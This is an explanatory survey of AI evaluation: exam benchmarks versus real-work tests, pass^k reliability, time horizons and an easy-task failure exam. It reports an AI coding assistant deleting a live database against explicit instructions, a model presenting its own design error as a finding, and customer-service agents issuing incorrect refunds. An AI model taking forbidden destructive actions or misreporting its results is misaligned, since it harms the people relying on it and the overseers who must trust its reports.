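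Medical exams allow a more direct test of whether a correct answer reflects reasoning. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues took multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. A model that works out the diagnosis should choose the new option, because the diagnosis is no longer listed. Relying on which answers usually go with which symptoms makes a wrong choice more likely.

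All six models did worse on the altered questions. Llama 3.3 70B lost 38 percentage points, GPT-4o 37, Gemini 2.0 Flash 34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26. The two models trained to reason at length lost less, with o3-mini dropping 16 points and DeepSeek-R1 9. There were only 68 questions, so a 9-point drop amounts to six questions. The exact order of the models is therefore not very reliable, but the large drops are less likely to be due to chance.

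The study shows that the original scores depended partly on the answer format, but it is weaker evidence that the models could not reason about medicine. "None of the other answers" is harder to choose because the test-taker has to rule out every alternative. People would probably lose some marks too, but Bedi and colleagues had no human group for comparison. The reasoning models' scores fell less, which suggests that this weakness was already shrinking in early 2025.

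A second medical experiment kept the cases the same and changed who was using the model. Bean and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

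| | Model given the whole scenario | Person using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chooses the right level of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than those without one. In the conversations, participants left out important symptoms, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones, which participants could not always tell apart.

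Doctors also meet patients who leave out symptoms, and they learn to ask about them. A written exam question normally supplies those symptoms, so the exam doesn't test this skill. The experiment required it, and the models did not show it. All three models date from 2024, so the result doesn't show how well people would do with a current model, which may ask better questions.

In the best-known legal result, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays had been graded, which casts doubt on the reported total of 298 out of 400. The percentile also appeared to be based on people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was at about the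 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time test-takers, and at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays among those who passed.

GPT-4's answers were the same in every comparison, and the reported score was still a clear pass. But the headline made a result that was average among qualified candidates look exceptional. The model was also weakest on the essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's work.

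### Tests built from real work

Researchers can avoid the inference from exam to job by giving models the work itself. Three large benchmarks do this in different ways.

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects, such as architectural designs, animations and web applications. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the result, using a paid professional's work as the standard.

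The third benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, comes from the University of California, Berkeley. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and about 150 of the tasks are public. An agent gets up to five hours on a virtual computer with the necessary files and software. One task is to move a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out of each frame and matching the colours.

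Programs grade most of these tasks by comparing the agent's finished files with the expert's. Many tasks also give no credit unless the agent meets a certain condition. For example, if its instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with something, it scores zero, however accurate the rest of the part would be. A professional's work would be judged similarly, because a customer cannot use an incomplete machine part.

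| Benchmark | What counts as success | Earlier leader | Later leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts prefer the model's work or call it a tie | GPT-4o, 12.4% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 74.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators find the work as good as a professional's, or better | Best agent at release, 2.5% | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | The work passes every check | GPT-5.5, 24.0% | Claude Opus 5.5, 38.2% |

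The GDPval figures are from Towards AI's *TAI #183*, which reported on GPT-5.2 at its release in December 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the first Remote Labor Index result to October 2025 and the latest to July 2026, with a slightly higher figure of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The later result on the Berkeley benchmark is from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, which tracks the benchmark's public tasks.

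GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have nearly the same standard of success, yet their best scores are far apart. Differences in the kind of work probably explain most of the gap. GDPval's tasks come with a brief and any necessary reference files, and the result is often a document, spreadsheet or presentation. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects can require a three-dimensional model or an edited soundtrack, which are much harder for current agents to produce and check. GDPval's comparisons also don't show how bad the losing work is. A model that wins seven of ten comparisons gets the same score whether it lost the other three narrowly or made a disastrous error in each.

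Claude Fable 5 scored 64.5% on Humanity's Last Exam and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the items differ in difficulty. It is more informative to compare the model with a typical freelancer, who would score far lower on the exam but does far better at the freelance work. The professionals whose projects make up the index completed them to a client's satisfaction, but few of them could answer more than a handful of the exam's questions on subjects such as hummingbird bones, Hebrew syllables and graph theory.

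Even a high score on another test of computer work can be misleading. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, passed 82% of Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The same model in the same software passed 23.3% of the 105 tasks in the Berkeley benchmark that run on Linux. The Berkeley tasks take longer and draw on many more professions, so the comparison does not show which difference accounts for most of the gap.

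Sun and colleagues examined the failed runs of a weaker combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code software. In about three quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of professional knowledge. The missing knowledge was often practical, so a model could lack it and still do very well on expert exams. Agents wrote a quick script where a professional would have opened specialised software. But an agent might also write a script because it handles graphical programs badly, even if it knows which program a professional would use.

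Sun and colleagues divide their public tasks into three overlapping groups by difficulty and coverage. On the 38 hardest, most combinations of model and software completed none, and the best completed one. On the 67 easiest, GPT-5.5 in Codex completed 38.1% and had an average score of 64.7%. The average is higher because it includes partial credit, so treating it as the share of tasks completed would overstate that share by more than 26 points.

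### An employer's test

Epoch AI found the same difference between partial and complete success when it tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded each result against the standards a human employee would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, and a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

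The 11 tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. The six models attempted each task once, without human help.

The best models did well at programming and data analysis, where the instructions were clear, and worse where they had to use judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A science exam would be unlikely to catch this mistake, because the examiner would already have designed the experiment. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable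 5.1 many examples of its own graphics, but the model produced a chart so crowded that readers would have struggled to understand it.

In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented Astra under the heading "A new standard for professional work". When Hong tested Astra later that month, it still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, like Claude Fable 5.2.

The eleven tasks in Epoch AI's test come from one research organisation and cannot represent office work in general. The model also got no comments on its first draft, which a new employee normally would. The test therefore measures whether a model can replace a worker without supervision, which is a much higher standard than helping one.

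Work tests also differ in which model they rank higher. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, against 6.3% for GPT-5.5. On the Berkeley benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, 24.0% against 22.0%, when each model ran in its own developer's software. An employer choosing between them would need to know which benchmark is closer to its own work. The Berkeley results also vary widely by field. The two models averaged between about 55% and 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but less than 25% in education.

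### Where exam scores remain useful, and which gaps have closed

Exam scores have still been a reasonable guide to the direction of progress, as models that improved at exams also became more useful at work. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 13.4% to 64.7%. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in roughly nine months, although the Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better supporting software.

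A high exam score only shows that a model has met one of a job's several requirements. A low score can be enough to rule the model out. For example, a model that fails a sound test of drug interactions is unsuitable for a job that requires knowing them, unless it can look them up reliably.

Some of the failures also came from the tests or from the people using the models, so not all of them should count against the models' knowledge. Wrong official answers on Humanity's Last Exam lowered scores. In the study by Bean and colleagues, part of the loss came from people who left out symptoms or ignored good advice.

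Recent models also do a good deal of real work. In GDPval comparisons, GPT-4o's work matched or beat a professional's about one time in eight, and GPT-5.2 Pro's about three times in four. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. On Snorkel AI's page for the Berkeley benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 completes 38.2% of tasks in Claude Code. In the original paper, the older Claude Opus 4.8 completed 15.8% of nearly the same number of public tasks.

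Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, goes further and calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as Mollick acknowledges, most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Mollick also says the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors. That description fits the cluttered chart and the misread experiment at Epoch AI better than the simple picture questions that leading models still sometimes get wrong.

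A model can save time well before it meets an employer's standard on every task. Suppose an assignment takes an employee 60 minutes, and checking a model's draft takes 15. The employee uses the draft if it is good enough and otherwise starts again. If 38% of drafts are good enough, the average time is 15 minutes plus 62% of 60, or about 52 minutes, which saves about eight minutes per assignment even though most drafts are rejected.

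The saving disappears if checking is slow, as it is for a legal brief in which someone has to look up every citation. If checking took 50 minutes, the model would save time only if more than 83% of its drafts were good enough. The calculation also assumes that the employee notices every bad draft, which is less likely when the mistakes are hard to see.

A gap closes in practice once a model meets the whole standard often enough and a person can quickly tell when it has not. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch AI has since partly automated that step in its daily work.

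## How often does a model succeed every time?

Epoch AI gave each model one attempt at each of its staff's tasks. A single attempt can show that a model falls short of an employer's standard, but not how often the model would repeat a good result.

### Three ways to count repeated attempts

Testers describe repeated attempts with three figures. pass@1 is the chance of success on a single attempt, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then for that task:

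pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's figures are the averages of these values over all its tasks, so two models with the same average p can differ greatly on individual tasks. Suppose Model A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while Model B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 66% | 99.99% |
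| Model B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Model A's chance of succeeding on all four attempts at a task, its pass^4, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%. It fails all four attempts on only one task in 10,000. Model B gets the same result each time it repeats a task, so its score doesn't change with the number of attempts.

Retrying makes Model A very useful if someone can tell a good result from a bad one. A programmer with a sound set of automatic tests can run it until the tests pass. Without such a check, Model A is hard to manage, because any task can go wrong on any day. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three attempts and refuses it on two, although the request and the policy are the same each time, which would give customers good reason to complain.

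Model B would give those customers the same result. A company can try each kind of task once to find the ones Model B fails, then give those to people, but this works only for tasks it has tried. On an unfamiliar task, either model has a 10% risk of failure, and retrying will not help if Model B fails.

Real models fall between these patterns. On Kelly and colleagues' questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a pass@1 of 68.7%, a pass@4 of 83.6% and a pass^4 of 52.6%. The last two figures would be about 99% and 22% if it had the same chance of success on every question, and both would be 68.7% if its result on each question never varied. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar mixture for GPT-5 on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had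 mixed results on the rest.

Testers have to estimate these figures from a limited number of attempts. Papers that report pass^k, such as *CAST* (2026), estimate it from the number of attempts at each task, n, and the number that succeeded, c. The standard estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If four of five attempts succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed success rate of 80% would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average, because good luck raises the square by more than equally bad luck lowers it.

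### How errors add up over a long task

A long task raises the same problem within a single attempt. If it has n steps that must all be right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

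An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would therefore complete little more than a third of 100-step tasks.

This arithmetic underestimates how often an agent succeeds if it notices and repairs its mistakes. An agent that gets 95% of steps right would complete a 20-step task 36% of the time without checks. If it checks each step, catches 90% of its errors and redoes those steps once with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 99.3%. It then completes the task 86% of the time.

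Retrying helps less if a step tends to fail again for the same reason. If the second try has only a 50% chance of success, the agent completes 57% of tasks. If the step is beyond the agent's ability, retrying doesn't help at all. Retrying also can't fix a mistake that is irreversible. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Running the step again would not have restored the data.

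Better recovery from mistakes seems to account for much of models' recent progress. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced time horizons and attributes their growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

### Customer-service agents

Researchers began using pass^k for agents with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tested agents on simulated customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a list of company rules, along with tools for looking up and changing records. After the conversation, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in, so an agent gets no credit if it is polite but makes the wrong booking. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

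Later versions make the conversations more like real ones. τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), the customer can also use tools, as a caller to technical support would. *CAST* describes τ-trait, which gives the simulated customers different personalities and adds telecom and telehealth tasks to the original retail and airline ones.

A 2025 audit of the original benchmark found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26, on which agents were much more accurate than on the full set. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong. Their consistency did not reliably improve, as one would expect, since a correct agent fails every attempt at a task with a wrong key, and always failing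 a task counts as consistent.

### Reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy, as the aviation and nuclear industries do. They defined 12 measures in four groups:

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task end the same way, take similar steps and cost similar amounts |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when they reword instructions, make tools fail or reformat data |
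| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and is higher for its successes |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are |

For a task with success rate p, the consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Model A would score 0.64 and Model B would score 1, although they are equally accurate. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does great damage in the remaining 1%.

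The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used the 26 sound airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and work with files. Over these two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but some did worse when an instruction was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Incorrect charges and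 refunds remained the most common violation.

The lack of progress on consistency may be partly due to the test. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their normal randomness. This puts newer models at a disadvantage, since they are more often reasoning models, though the results still fairly describe what a customer would get. The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and 26 airline tasks are too few to separate models with similar scores. The 15 models tested include none of the leading models at the end of 2026.

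A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one could argue that improving accuracy will eventually make models reliable. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from always succeeding on realistic tasks, and that testers will keep writing harder ones. The argument is stronger for a single job than for agents in general. Processing refunds does not become harder when someone publishes a harder benchmark, so a model could eventually become accurate enough at it for the distinction between accuracy and reliability to matter little. Until then, the accuracy a job requires depends on who checks the work. A model that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be a good assistant to someone who reviews its output, but a poor choice for issuing refunds unsupervised.

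*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, adds two dimensions for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory: whether they can recover from a failure, and whether people can govern them. It also warns that agents' rankings can change with the sample of tasks, the running conditions and the judge. Reliability tests therefore need to be repeated too.

### How much shorter the task becomes

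METR's time horizons show how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed at them more often. METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take humans, and fits a curve to an agent's success rate at different lengths. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a reduction of more than four fifths.

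If failures came only from compounding errors, with every minute of work carrying the same risk of ruining the task, the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The reported figure is lower, which suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard. The model can't do some short tasks but can do some long ones fairly reliably.

The values for newer models are much less certain. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. After METR corrected an error in its method in early March, the revised 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for many of those are estimated, not measured.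 METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its newer capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes models as getting harder to measure.

The 80% horizon is also less independent of the 50% horizon than it looks, because both come from a curve with only two adjustable numbers, its position and its steepness. If a new model succeeds on more of the longest tasks than an earlier model but does equally well on the short ones, its fitted curve is flatter, and its 80% horizon can be lower. Higher success levels depend even more on the curve's assumed shape. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken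 tasks could change the result.

Two later analyses show how much the horizons depend on the human times. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this range, where a small change in success rates can change the horizon greatly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon.

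METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's coding agents did on its own researchers' tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. Success varied widely by type of work. The agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

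*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results. The extrapolated horizon for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam matched the models more closely, the ratios were still 33 and 41.

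These ratios probably overstate the difference. Naam's source reconstructed the horizons on one side of the comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so METR did not measure them directly. Staff may also have given the agents some impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%. But OpenAI's figures suggest that success falls slowly as real work tasks get longer. Its agents completed nearly half of multi-hour tasks but reached 80% only on tasks of a few minutes.

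### Small changes to a question

A reliable model should also give the right answer when someone changes the details of a question without making it harder. The best-known test of this is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024. GSM-Symbolic turns 100 school-level problems from GSM8K into templates whose names and numbers can vary, according to *LPDS* (2026). A problem about Sophie's 31 blocks could become one about Liam's 47 marbles, and the steps to solve it would be the same. Models did worse on the variants, and many readers took this as evidence that they had memorised the original problems or patterns like them.

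*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) questions part of that evidence. It retested open models with suitable statistical methods, and for five of them the difference between originals and variants disappeared under every prompt tried. With 100 questions and 85% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, so a drop of two or three points could be chance. Accuracy can also drop because the variants are harder, for example if their numbers are larger. The retest covered only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how current models behave.

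*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models it tested handled most changes to wording and format. Irrelevant context, which had misled many earlier models, caused a collapse only in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The effect of irrelevant context on school arithmetic has clearly shrunk.

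Small changes to a problem can still affect accuracy in harder mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) rewrote olympiad-level problems by renaming variables, adding typing errors or irrelevant facts, or moving the same mathematics to a different setting. Frontier models lost accuracy on some of these versions. The paper presents selected examples, so it shows that such weaknesses exist but not how common they are. The two results are consistent if small changes matter mostly when a problem is near the limit of a model's ability.

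### What a test without failures proves

A model that makes no mistakes on 300 tasks could still have a true failure rate above zero. If that rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 tasks, the bound is 0.99%. It is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the model fails less than 1% of the time, and 3,000 support a claim of less than 0.1%.

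Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the company would need roughly 475 trials to support the same claim of 1%.

As Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, the rule assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task may not be. Suppose the company had run 30 tasks ten times each. Model B would pass all 300 attempts if none of the 30 tasks were among the tenth it cannot do, which has a probability of 0.9^30, or about 4%. For a model like that, the 300 clean attempts count as only 30 independent trials, so they support a failure rate below 10%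 rather than below 1%.

The tasks must also be a random sample of the work the model will do, and the model, its settings and its scaffold must stay the same afterwards. If the company adjusts its instructions after each failure until the model passes, it needs a fresh set of tasks for the final count. The grading has to be accurate as well, because if the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

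Winkler and colleagues also argue for using existing knowledge of the failure rate, which matters most when there are few trials. Ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate, but good records of similar cases could justify expecting a much lower rate. For language models, the usefulness of such records depends on how similar the earlier cases are, and a previous model's record may be a poor guide if the new model fails on different tasks.

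This kind of testing cannot practically confirm very low failure rates. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that by trial alone would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Safety-critical industries therefore also study in advance how a system could fail. The US nuclear regulator, for example, models thousands of ways a reactor could go wrong.

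## Why do the strongest models still fail easy tasks?

Repeated trials show how often a model fails, but not why. Failures on easy tasks are the hardest to explain, and they matter because people rarely check easy work. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Humanity's First Exam, the Google benchmark with the question about steaming coffee mugs.

### How the exam was built

Kelly and colleagues began with mistakes that people had posted on social media after the release of new models. They used these and other failures to identify 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, sorting a list or following the direction of an arrow. They then wrote new questions that each tested one skill.

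A question qualified as a "seed" only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each seed also had to meet three criteria: simplicity (the task and the mistake are easy to explain), relatability (people can solve the task with common sense or perception alone) and shock value (a failure looks absurd given what else the model can do).

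For each seed, the researchers wrote variants that changed the names, the order of the clauses or the look of the picture but were meant to require the same skill. Each variant also had to cause at least one failure, this time among seven models. The final exam has 136 families, each with one seed and three variants, or 544 questions in total.

In one family of coloured-letter questions, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a sentence, ignoring one-letter words. The variants ask about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, the vowels in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. They change the task as well as the wording, since finding the second consonant takes one more step than finding the second letter.

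Four people tried each seed using only pen and paper. The researchers dropped 64 of the 315 families because fewer than three of the four solved the seed. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251, mostly because a question was ambiguous, an answer was wrong or the variants had changed the task. The audit found so many faults that a few probably remain in the final exam.

### Sixteen correct answers

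The main score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly, four times each. If any of those 16 answers is wrong, the model fails the family. The researchers estimated this chance from six attempts at each question.

The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues compare the family score with the chance that at least one of the 16 outputs is correct. That chance was at least 98.5% for every model, and it exceeded the family score by amounts ranging from 7.6 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

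Some drop is inevitable because 16 successes are harder to get than one. The table compares the actual family scores with two predictions. The first treats all 16 outputs as independent and raises the single-attempt success rate to the 16th power. The second treats only the four questions as independent. It uses the probability that all four attempts at a question succeed, which already includes any tendency to repeat the same mistake.

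| Model | One attempt | All 16, if every output is independent | All 16, if only the questions are independent | All 16, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

Gemini 4 Carbon did much better than 49% because it tends to fail the same questions repeatedly. But it did only slightly better than 77%, so failing one question in a family is only weak evidence that it will fail the other three. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failures had them on just one question. These models can usually identify colours or count objects, but they fail on a particular picture or wording.

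Refusals explain a small part of the drop for Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer on 1.6% of attempts, and its family score would be 67.4% if those refusals counted as correct.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying capability, because they nearly always get at least one of the 16 outputs right. That standard is very lenient, since a model can meet it by solving only the easiest of four questions. On individual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right with one attempt and 97.9% when one success in four attempts was enough. Retrying therefore barely improves its score, and it gets about 11 questions wrong practically every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

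Asking a model from another company is also a weaker check than it seems, because models from different companies tend to fail the same questions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, compared with 11 in 324 for the family's other three questions. The researchers checked this family by hand and found it sound, which matters because so much disagreement can mean the official answer is wrong. They don't have evidence that the variant is easy for people, because people tried only the seed questions.

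### Questions chosen because models failed them

The exam keeps only questions that earlier models failed, so its error rates are higher than those in everyday use, possibly many times higher. Suppose the writers had to try 10,000 easy questions to find these 544. GPT-6.2 Astra gets about 2.2% of its attempts wrong, the equivalent of 12 questions. If it never failed any of the other 9,456, its error rate on all 10,000 would be about 0.12%. The real figure could be higher, because a new model may fail questions that older ones answered correctly.

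The filter has probably distorted comparisons between the newest models less, since 16 of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. It is more of a problem for comparisons with older models such as GPT-5.5, which was on the panel that selected the questions and has a family score of 51.7%. But most of the improvement since then must be real, because GPT-5.6 Sol was not on the panel and scored only 54.2%, while GPT-6 Astra reached 83.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra 92.4%.

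The human baseline does not show that people are more reliable than the best models on these questions. People got 90.8% of the final seeds right, which is lower than the single-attempt rates of all 12 leading models. This figure somewhat overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers had removed the seeds that people did worst on. Across all 315 candidate seeds, people got 80.3% right. Nobody measured how often a person gets 16 out of 16. If a person had a 90.8% chance on each answer and made mistakes independently, they would do so about 21% of the time, but people may well repeat their mistakes too.

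### Why more reasoning helps so little with pictures

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Visual errors make up such a large share partly because 58% of the questions include a picture. But the nine best models also did worse on those questions, with family scores of 64% to 89%, compared with 83% to 97% on text questions.

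Many of the mistakes are small. In 40% of cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 16%, the mistake involved something partly hidden, such as one key behind another on a ring. These shares are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, assigned the causes after reading one wrong answer per case, though Gemini 4 Carbon chose the same cause 84% of the time.

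Higher reasoning effort usually helps much more with text than with pictures. The table shows family scores at low effort and at the highest effort. The text column covers arithmetic, sorting, editing strings of symbols and following unusual instructions, though a few of its questions include a picture.

| Model | Mostly text: low effort | Mostly text: highest effort | Vision: low effort | Vision: highest effort |
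|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% | 85.3% | 35.9% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% | 93.3% | 62.1% | 47.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points on vision with more reasoning, so reasoning can help there. Gemini 4 Hydrogen did worse, but with only 51 vision families this could be chance. Averaged over all 18 models, extra reasoning effort added 26 points on editing and reordering strings but only 2 on counting objects. If a model has misread the picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts.

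### Which easy errors have gone

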